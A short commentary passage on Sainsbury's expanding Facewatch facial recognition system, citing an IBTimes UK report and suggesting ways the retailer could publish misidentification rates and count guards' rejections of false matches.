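According to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion After Misidentification Chaos*, Sainsbury's logs the misidentifications that customers report and uses them to review how staff handle alerts. The retailer therefore has better information than any reporter, and could publish the number of logged cases per thousand alerts. A rise in cases wouldn't by itself show that staff were getting worse, because the system expanded from two Sainsbury's shops in September 2025 to more than 55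 by July 2026.

Press reports don't show how often guards correctly reject a false match. If a guard compares the alert on the phone with a shopper's face and presses "no match", the shopper never learns of the alert. Facewatch could count these rejections and have an analyst recheck a sample of the faces before it deletes them.
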